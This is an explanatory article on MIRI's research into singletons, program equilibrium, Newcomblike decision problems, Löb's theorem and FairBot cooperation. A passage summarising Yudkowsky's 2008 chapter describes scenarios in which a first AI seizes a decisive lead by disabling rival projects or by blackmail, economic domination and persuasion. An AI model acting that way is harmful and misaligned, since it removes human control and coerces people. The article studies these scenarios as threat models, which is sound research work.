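# Robust cooperation, modal agents and acausal trade in MIRI's research on a single superintelligence

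## The single-AI premise and the basic terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it was renamed in 2013. Its researchers long expected one AI system to pull far ahead of every rival and largely determine the future on its own. Yet some of their best-known mathematics concerns several agents: programs that read each other's source code before playing a game, agents that face copies or predictors of themselves, and agents that trade without ever meeting. Economists had started working on some of these problems before MIRI existed. Several of the answers were later taken up in Cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems and people can reach jointly good outcomes despite differing interests.

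How odd this is depends on how firmly the researchers assumed there would be a single AI, and their texts differ considerably on that.

### What a singleton is

The usual word for the premise is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would qualify. So would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favored one another, which gave outsiders a reason to join.

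According to Bostrom, all these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. A singleton solves them by setting and enforcing the rules. Game theory mostly studies what players can achieve without such an authority, so a researcher who expects a singleton might seem to have little use for it.

The definition allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It also allows many singletons to exist at once, provided they are too far apart to affect each other. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. The possibility of multiple singletons matters for acausal trade, in which agents that cannot affect each other each act for the other's benefit.

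Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long historical trend from bands to nation states and international bodies, and to the chance that one group gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) and then stops others from catching up. He also warned that a bad singleton would have no neighbors to overtake it or take in its emigrants, as a bad state can. His hypothesis sets no date and does not require AI. MIRI made the narrower and bolder claim that the first AI able to improve itself would gain the decisive lead.

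### How far MIRI's research presupposed one

In 2004 the premise was mostly background. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he then wanted an AI to work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agree. The plan involved only one AI. The institute would solve the technical problems and start its superintelligence before anyone else built a cruder program that merely improved itself, because he expected such a program to kill everyone. When readers asked where the first such system would get the power to decide everything, Yudkowsky answered in a few lines and referred them to two other documents.

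The rivals in the essay are human projects, not AIs. Yudkowsky imagined removing every project that wanted to take over the world and every project too careless to fear its own mistakes, and asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He did not know, but he thought the projects could agree not to care for as long as they did not know either. He added: "A determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma." This is almost trivially true of one player, because anyone can choose to cooperate. It leaves open whether the other player will also cooperate, which is the question the later mathematics starts from.

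Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) gives the argument for the premise. It describes a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence. The effect needs two assumptions, which the LessWrong post *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* quotes in full. The first is that if the first AI across the threshold is hostile, it can wipe out humanity. The second is that if it is friendly, it can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to secure humanity's survival.

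Yudkowsky gave three ways in which this could happen:

- An AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, at a time when projects are so few that no other reaches the same point before the first can overcome all opposition.
- Two AIs run close together. One cracks protein folding three days before the other and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough to disable the other's research.
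- The first AI to absorb the Internet keeps it from the others, then slows their makers by economic domination, blackmail or persuasion.

The second scenario matters most to a reader interested in game theory, because it contains two very capable AIs but leaves them no time to be rivals. The argument depends on how fast an AI could think. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do about 19,500 years of thinking in a week, by the chapter's estimate.

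Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the odds, but he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course. He also argued that planning for a first mover made sense regardless of the odds, because plans made for slow growth fail catastrophically if a first mover appears, whereas work done for a first mover is still useful if none does. The chapter explicitly provides for a world of many AIs as a fallback. He wrote that it should then be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly, which can work so long as no single bad one can do catastrophic damage.

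The same chapter treats absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption, because if an AI would hurt people given unlimited power, its design is already wrong. This is a sensible stress test for an AI's goals, but it is poorly suited to testing how an AI deals with its equals, since an agent with absolute power has no equals.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the single-AI premise in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is slang for a sudden jump in an AI's ability). A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* summarized the two positions. According to the reader, Hanson thought that no one group would probably become dominant once computers could run emulations of human brains. Yudkowsky expected that by the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence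 far exceeds human intelligence, there would be either one dominant group or several powers with a high likelihood of total war between them. The reader thought both could be right if a long time passed between the first emulations and the singularity. Yudkowsky still treated the

question as open in a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which has a section on "local versus distributed" intelligence explosions.

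By the time MIRI set out its technical program, it still wrote about a single AI but no longer argued that there would be only one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how to create "an agent" that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals for it, and how to ensure that it helps its programmers to correct it. They wrote of "the agent" and "the system" throughout, and none of their research topics was how separately built AIs would behave towards each other. They chose problems that were tractable, neglected, specific to alignment and unsafe to hand over to machines, and these criteria do not depend on how many AIs there will be. Most of the problems would also face someone building one of many AIs.

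The singular "the agent" is weak evidence of belief in a singleton, since textbooks on decision theory use it too. A passage on ethics is stronger evidence, because Soares and Fallenstein discuss building "autonomous agents that will have a dominant ability to determine the future", though "agents" is plural. Their discussion of decision theory explicitly includes other actors, since the agent must choose well among others who predict its choices.

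### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two theories of choice

Almost every case uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. The same holds for the column player. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. If they played repeatedly, each could punish the other's defections in later rounds, but they can't do this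 in a one-shot game, which is played only once.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player would gain a point by switching to defection.

The dominance argument takes the other player's choice as fixed, which is reasonable for two people in separate rooms. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before acting. The assumption is no longer reasonable there, because submitting a different program may change what the opponent's program does. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, and it can include cooperation.

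Causal decision theory is one of philosophers' two standard accounts of what a rational agent should do when its choice is linked to something it cannot influence. An agent that follows it ranks acts by what each would cause, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs the act. An agent that follows it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too.

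### Provability and Löb's theorem

A program that reads its opponent's code still has to work out what that code will do. If it runs the code, it may never finish, because the opponent may be running the first program in turn. MIRI's researchers instead had their programs look for proofs about what the opponent will do.

A formal system has axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and any such string can be encoded as a number, so PA can also express claims like "this program cooperates with that one" and even "this sentence has a proof in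 PA".

The box symbol abbreviates the last kind of claim. □A is the statement, made inside the system, that A has a proof in the system. If A is "program P cooperates with program Q", then □A is "PA has a proof that P cooperates with Q". A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so the statement in PA that PA is consistent is ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction".

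Anyone who trusts PA will accept, for every A, that if PA proves A then A is true. In symbols this is □A → A, and one might expect PA to prove it as a matter of course. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it does not:

*Löb's theorem.* If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

So PA can prove that it is reliable about A, meaning that A is true if PA proves it, only when it can prove A itself. If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, it cannot prove even that the sentence would be true if PA proved it. The theorem is surprising because "if there is a proof of A, then A" seems to give no reason to believe A, yet a proof of that conditional guarantees a proof of A.

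The derivation uses three facts about □. First, if PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable. Second, PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. Third, PA proves □A → □□A. The derivation also uses a self-referential sentence L that PA proves is equivalent to □L → A. L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A", and Kurt Gödel showed how to build sentences of this kind. The derivation then assumes that PA proves □A → A.

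1. PA proves L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first two facts, PA proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives □L → □A.
4. The assumption turns □A into A, so PA proves □L → A.
5. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
6. By the first fact PA then proves □L, and step 4 delivers A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

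Löb's theorem caused a problem in MIRI's work on a single AI. Soares and Fallenstein listed this "Löbian obstacle" among their open problems. An AI that builds a smarter successor would ideally reason that the successor's proofs are sound because they use the same methods as its own, but formal systems cannot safely endorse themselves in that way. The theorem turned out to be useful for cooperation between two programs. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, this condition seems hopelessly circular, but Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate.

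### The cases from 1984 to 2026

In 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee described programs that recognize their own copies and cooperate with them, and in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea of program equilibrium. Researchers around MIRI replaced the check for identical code with a search for proofs, and by 2014 they had programs that cooperate with many differently written opponents without being exploitable. MIRI's agenda that year listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem. These are claims about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not actually give. Reflective oracles, an idealized device that lets agents predict others as powerful as themselves, followed in 2015, and a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time to search for proofs followed in 2016. Trade between agents that never meet was first discussed informally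 and had a book-length treatment by 2017. Work on how such agents might divide their gains developed over the same period and continued into the 2020s. Cooperative AI took shape as a field around 2020. By then, other researchers had begun to replace proofs with simulation. In the most recent work, up to 2026, language models read and write the programs.

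## Copies, predictors and blackmailers: why a program about one AI studied games

### An agent and its copy

The decision theory section of MIRI's 2014 agenda centers on a game between an AI and itself. A deterministic agent, one that always gives the same output for the same input, plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy. Neither can affect the other, and each knows that the other is identical. Soares and Fallenstein used this case to show how hard it is to say what "would happen" if an agent took some action. A deterministic program will do only one thing, so comparing its options means describing a world in which it does something else and deciding what the copy does in that world.

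The companion paper *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the standard answer, which comes from causal decision theory. The agent assigns some probability p that the copy will cooperate and holds p fixed.

- Cooperating pays 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 2p.
- Defecting pays 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

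Defecting scores exactly one point more than cooperating, whatever p is. The agent therefore defects, and its copy, which runs the same code, does too, so each gets 1.

The calculation goes wrong by including a payoff of 3 that neither copy can get. To get it, one copy would have to defect while the other cooperated, but identical programs with identical inputs always make the same choice. Only two outcomes are possible: both cooperate and each get 2, or both defect and each get 1. An agent that took this into account would cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

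Many decision theorists still think it rational to defect against a perfect copy, because whatever the copy does, defecting earns one more point. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that a programmer who can rewrite one of the two agents after the copying but before the game should make it defect. But they thought a programmer writing an agent that will later play its own copy should make it cooperate. The two sides still disagree about which of these situations the agent is in when it deliberates. Defenders of causal decision theory think it is choosing a single act, while Soares and Fallenstein thought it should reason as if it were choosing the output of an algorithm that runs in two places.

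The argument for cooperating is older than MIRI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named it "superrationality" in 1983, and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had argued along similar lines in the 1960s. A superrational player assumes that a problem that looks the same to everyone has one right answer, and that all the players are rational enough to find it. The player therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. This is a bold assumption about people, since two clever people often disagree, but two copies of a deterministic program will always make the same choice when given the same input.

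### Imperfect copies and predictors

Soares and Fallenstein argued that extreme cases help show what a good decision is, even though the world is full of chance and hardly anyone meets an exact copy of themselves. They added that the copy need not be exact. They thought it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that is sure to do the same as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time.

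The payoffs bear this out. Let m be the probability that the opponent's action matches the agent's.

- Cooperating pays 2 if the actions match and 0 if they don't, which averages 2m.
- Defecting pays 1 if they match and 3 if they don't, which averages m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m.

Cooperating is better when 2m > 3 − 2m, that is, when m is above 0.75. At m = 0.9, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting yields 1.2. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 3, m would have to exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, so defecting would be better against the 90% opponent. A causal decision theorist would reject this calculation because it lets the agent's choice shift the odds of an action that the choice cannot influence.

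It is also unclear what counts as a match. The agenda mentions an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language and another that does the same thing only 98% of the time. In these examples someone has stipulated the value of m. A real agent would have to work out m from the other program's code, which runs into the open problem of logical counterfactuals.

Problems of this kind are called *Newcomblike*, after a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a box only if it expects the chooser to leave a smaller sum behind. They arise whenever something in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the chooser's decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein gave an example in which an AI plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy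 whether it will cooperate. If they cooperate exactly when they expect the AI to, its expected payoffs are again 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

This example explains much of why a program about one AI studied games. The game needs only one AI and someone who has read its code, and any AI under development has such people around it.

### Two kinds of blackmail

An agent that follows evidential decision theory cooperates with its copy, but this doesn't settle which theory to build into a machine. Such an agent does very badly in *evidential blackmail*, a problem that Soares and Fallenstein constructed.

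An AI has grown rich on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, and the scandal would cost the AI $150 million. A researcher known to be honest, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains this rule without revealing which case applies.

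Once the message has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is conclusive evidence that there is one. The evidential agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million, and pays. Yet the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. It only buys good news. Working out what happens to each type of agent before any message arrives shows how costly this is:

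| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

A causal agent refuses, since paying cannot affect whether the scandal happened. But it gives in to *counterfactual blackmail*, in which the researcher has written a computer virus that will crash the market and cost both the researcher and the AI at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI will stop it. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

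Once the virus is out, the causal agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million or more if it doesn't, so it pays. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus, but would not release it or demand money if the agent were going to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is for the agent to choose a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe, and to follow it even after making the observation. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, includes this idea. The best policy here is to refuse. The uncomfortable consequence is that an agent that does find the virus released must still refuse and take the larger loss. This never happens with a perfect predictor, but it might with a fallible one. Suppose the researcher always recognizes an agent that would pay, and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability q. With damage of exactly $150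 million, refusing costs $150q million on average and paying costs $100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as q is below two thirds.

### Could the AI repair its own decision theory?

Soares and Fallenstein took seriously the objection that a capable AI would presumably notice that it keeps losing money to blackmailers and rewrite itself. If the objection were right, the research would be unnecessary. They agreed that a causal agent would fix part of the problem. If it expects to be copied and then to play against its copy, it first rewrites itself to cooperate, because it calculates that it will get 2 if it does and 1 if it stays as it is.

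If the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, it declines, because it believes its choice can no longer influence the copy. Its preferences haven't changed. A causal agent that modifies itself will therefore do well in Newcomblike problems that begin after the modification but still do badly in those that began before it.

*Retro blackmail* exploits this gap. The threat is the same virus, but the researcher now has a copy of the AI's original source code, and the AI can modify itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. The AI could commit itself to refusing, and the researcher would foresee that from the original code. The causal agent doesn't do this, because it reasons that the researcher is studying another instance of it, whose choices it doesn't control, and that if the blackmail is coming anyway, it had better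 remain free to pay. Under one model of the situation, it would even spend $49 million to avoid being committed to refusing, since it expects to lose $150 million with the commitment and $100 million without it.

The example is contrived, since it assumes a perfect predictor and an honest, timid blackmailer. But it shows that a more intelligent agent would not necessarily fix the flaw, because it would judge each proposed fix by the same flawed standard.

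Another proposal is to have the AI work out which decision theory people would want it to use. *Indirect decision theory*, a page on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, argues that people can delegate understanding decision theory to AI. Soares and Fallenstein considered a similar plan as a fallback. They worried that people would first have to trust the system to choose a decision theory well, and they doubted that current decision theory was good enough even for that.

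### The reasons the researchers gave

The researchers and their associates gave several reasons for working on such puzzles, and an objection to one often leaves the others standing.

MIRI's researchers most often said that they studied these puzzles as test cases for a theory of good reasoning. In footnotes to both 2014 papers, Soares and Fallenstein explained why they called a two-player problem decision theory. They wanted a procedure that reliably finds the best available action in every setting, including those with no clear line between the agent and its environment, and its name mattered less to them. "Game theory informs, but does not define, this area of research," they wrote. A game theorist starts from a list of players, but an AI that finds its own algorithm running on another machine may not know whether to treat it as a player, part of the environment or part of itself. When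 Soares and Fallenstein mentioned the new results on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, they valued them as a way to study counterfactuals and didn't present them as a plan for relations between AIs.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was blunter a few years later, in *Comment on decision theory* (2018). He wrote that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals, coordination and related topics were confusing, and the confusion was a sign of gaps in anyone's understanding of good reasoning. The purpose was not to make sure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". He compared working without this understanding to building a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory. Trial and error might succeed, as evolution did with humans, but the builders would be "flying blind" and could not predict which designs were safe or find the root causes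 of faults.

Nate Soares put the point more mathematically in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). A function takes the AI's next action and returns how good the world is if the AI takes it, and choosing an action means finding an input that makes the output large. We need decision theory to pick the right version of that "if". In the copy dilemma, defecting scores higher if the copy's action is held fixed, and cooperating scores higher if both actions change together, so an AI with perfectly good goals could still choose badly.

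A more practical reason was to make agents harder for predictors to exploit. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that anyone who knew how a causal or evidential agent decides could exploit its flaws, and they illustrated this with blackmail problems. This reason carried less weight in the later statements. Soares wrote in 2016 that MIRI usually chose its research by trying to design a safe AI in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looking for obstacles that its researchers couldn't overcome even then. In most cases, he wrote, they didn't work backwards from imagined disasters.

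The single-AI premise also weakens the case for resistance to exploitation and blackmail. An AI with a decisive lead could stop anyone from building a machine able to exploit it, and could probably deal with human blackmailers too. It would be vulnerable mainly before it gained the lead, when people might hold its code, and to agents it could never reach. Those agents provide a further reason for the research, since distant superintelligences might threaten the AI or trade with it acausally. This reason holds even if there is only one superintelligence on Earth, because its lead there would not remove the distant ones.

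Curiosity was partly behind the research too. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), Wei Dai listed progress on intellectual puzzles such as free will among his reasons, along with learning about the nature of rationality and understanding how flawed decision procedures might make an AI fail. He was not optimistic that people could solve decision theory definitively, and thought any potentially superintelligent AI would have to be able to find and correct its own flaws. When a commenter asked why he hadn't picked a problem with more direct uses, Dai replied that he had not been arguing for decision theory over other research. But it seemed to him more tractable than, say, finding out whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience, because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes real progress easier to recognize. He conceded that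 the lack of clear progress in recent years counted against this view.

### Does the work bear on real AI systems?

The best-documented challenge came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had four technical advisors and eight academics assess recent MIRI research in 2016. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and tentatively judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It then gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. The advisors agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. That looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, as all the leading AI systems use deep learning.

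Of the five results that the reviewers examined, four concerned uncertainty about logical statements and one concerned systems that reason about themselves. None was on decision theory, so the finding of limited progress is little evidence about the work on games. The judgment of relevance does apply to that work, because the advisors considered the agenda's problems as a whole. The advisors disagreed, and some thought that solutions could be beneficial. The most optimistic was Paul Christiano, who had thought about such topics longest and had worked with MIRI. The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3.75 million over three years, while again noting its reservations (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

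Soares accepted much of the criticism. He too expected that practical AI systems would rely on rules of thumb and would almost certainly not be built on logic. But he argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. He traced the remaining disagreement mostly to two questions that a better theorem about the Prisoner's Dilemma would not settle: how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe without understanding in principle how it reasons, and how far basic research can change which kind of AI gets built first. He was more pessimistic than the reviewers about the first and more hopeful about the second.

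The argument went on for years, partly because people were defending and attacking different claims. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four claims. The most modest, which they attributed to Dai, is that the research produces some useful knowledge. The claim they found most often among MIRI's staff is that AI cannot be made safe while people remain so confused about agents and reasoning. The two more ambitious claims are that a precise theory of rationality would let people build a safe AI from the ground up, and that it would let them predict what any AI will do.

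Critics mostly objected to the ambitious versions. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy argued that similar idealized theories, such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learning agent with unlimited computing power, had apparently not been applicable to real systems. This is a reason to doubt that such theories can serve as a blueprint for building AI. It is a weaker objection to Bensinger's more modest claim that clearer concepts help the people who build it, though that claim is also harder to test. According to Rice and Manheim, some machine learning researchers reply that studying actual systems also clears up confusion and may do so faster. Rice and Manheim also report an objection that applies even to the modest claim: a better theory of decisions might make AI more capable sooner and leave less time to make it safe. Dai himself gave this in 2012 as a reason he had stopped working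 on decision theory.

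## From exact copies to FairBot

Economists and game theorists had found a way for two programs to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma long before MIRI took up the problem. Each player submits a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard independently reached the same result in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). The idea appeared again in a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein and in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The program is now usually called CliqueBot, a name from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), because it cooperates only with a clique of programs identical to itself.

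### How a program recognizes its own code

To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs access to its own code. Pasting the program into itself doesn't work, because the pasted copy would need to contain another copy, and so on forever. Tennenholtz avoided this problem by using a programming language in which each player's code has a name that any program can refer to.

Howard showed that a program can manage without this help. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the first part of the opponent's code matches the quoted text and that the rest is that same text inside quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes both checks. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store those instructions as data, and a line that marks the end. Programmers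 call this technique *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Suppose the row player submits CliqueBot. The column player can then do one of two things:

- Submit exactly the same code. Both programs cooperate, and the column player gets 2.
- Submit anything else. CliqueBot defects, so the column player gets 1 if the other program defects and 0 if it cooperates.

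CliqueBot is therefore each player's best reply to CliqueBot. It is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too.

Howard imagined a tournament between five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, in which every program plays every other once. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector scores 1 point against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

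Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. No program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects, so if both players submit such programs, neither can gain by switching.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the idea to every game with finitely many players and strategies. A player's *threat point* is the highest payoff the player can get when all the others choose their strategies to keep it as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the opponent's most harmful move is to defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1. He proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by some choice of strategies, including randomized ones, and it gives each player at least their threat point.

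The proof uses a more elaborate CliqueBot. If all the programs are identical, each plays its part in the intended outcome. If one player submits a different program, the others play strategies that hold that player to the threat point. Economists call such results *folk theorems* and had long known similar ones for repeated games, where players punish a defection in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs can still punish a deviation because they detect it in the code before they act.

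The payoffs need not be equal. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the two programs differ, defect. If they are the same, cooperate when playing as Row, and cooperate with probability 0.6 when playing as Column." Row then gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 on average, and Column gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Row gets half as much as Column, but any other program would earn Row at most 1. Column's probability of cooperating could fall as low as 0.5, where Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.5.

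The theorem therefore leaves many equilibria and gives no way to choose between them. If Row submits a program that favors Row and Column submits one that favors Column, the programs differ, so both defect. In Tennenholtz's model, the programs also randomize independently. Fortnow (2008) reports in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Kalai and colleagues proved a general folk theorem for correlated play, in which a single coin toss, for example, can decide what both players do.

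### One added comment ends cooperation

If one of two CliqueBots contains the comment "version 2" (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) and the other doesn't, their code differs and both defect. Each player gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate and chose the same method.

Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces would split a population of such programs into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026). One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". These programs defect against each other. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein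 and colleagues, points out that the first two programs of this kind would do the same, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee used a formula from mathematical logic.

Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact code. This is harder if they write their programs independently, or if the programs also do many other things. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the rest could differ. The economist Mikio Nakayama later defined a "kinship-recognizing program" that cooperates with a wider class of similar programs. A player could also give their program a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of every one in advance and make sure each would cooperate in return.

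Researchers usually say that CliqueBot lacks robustness, though Oesterheld told Filan that they rarely define the term formally. Most people want a program that decides by what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. Defining a robust program as one that treats two opponents alike if they behave alike does not capture this, because two CliqueBots with different comments do not quite behave alike. Each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's.

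### Why the programs cannot simply run each other

The obvious way for a program to predict its opponent's action is to run the opponent, but this fails if the opponent uses the same method. Suppose program P runs its opponent Q on P's code and then copies Q's action. This works if Q always cooperates or always defects. But if Q also simulates its opponent, P runs Q, which runs P, which runs Q again, and so on without end, so neither program ever gives an answer.

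Howard saw this problem and required every program in his imagined tournament to answer within a fixed time. This guarantees an answer, but two programs that defect when time runs out will defect against each other. Later researchers found ways to make simulation halt, for instance by having a program occasionally cooperate without simulating anything.

A proof can avoid the regress because it can show what a program does without running it. For example, checking that every branch of a program's code ends in cooperation may be enough to prove that the program always cooperates.

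### FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. Like CliqueBot, it can refer to its own code by quining, so it can search for proofs about what the opponent does against FairBot.

There are infinitely many possible proofs, so a real program could search forever without ruling them all out. Barasz and colleagues therefore mostly treated FairBot as an idealized agent that cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none does. A practical version needs a proof budget, a limit on the length of the proofs it checks.

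Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Neither has to wait for the other to go first, as each would if they simulated each other.

Suppose different people wrote the two programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". As before, □A means that PA has a proof of A.

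1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. The first holds because FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ does, and the second because FairBot₁ follows the same rule. PA can verify both from the code.
2. PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". This just combines the two statements from step 1: if both A and B have proofs, both programs cooperate.
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since anyone with a proof of "A and B" can derive A from it, and B as well.
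4. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), by chaining steps 3 and 2. In words, if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Step 4 shows only that if PA proves the statement "both programs cooperate", then both programs cooperate. This is the form that Löb's theorem requires, and the theorem implies that PA does prove the statement. PA therefore proves both A and B, so FairBot₁ finds a proof of B and cooperates, and FairBot₂ finds a proof of A and cooperates too.

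The argument is shorter for two exact copies. If C is the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy, PA proves □C → C directly from the code, and Löb's theorem gives C. Barasz and colleagues called the longer version the real proof because it does not assume that the programs are the same. It needs only the two conditionals in step 1, so the programs can differ in comments, spacing and programming language. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common one strong enough for the argument. But PA must be able to prove from each program's code that the program follows the FairBot rule, so a programmer could prevent cooperation by disguising the code thoroughly enough.

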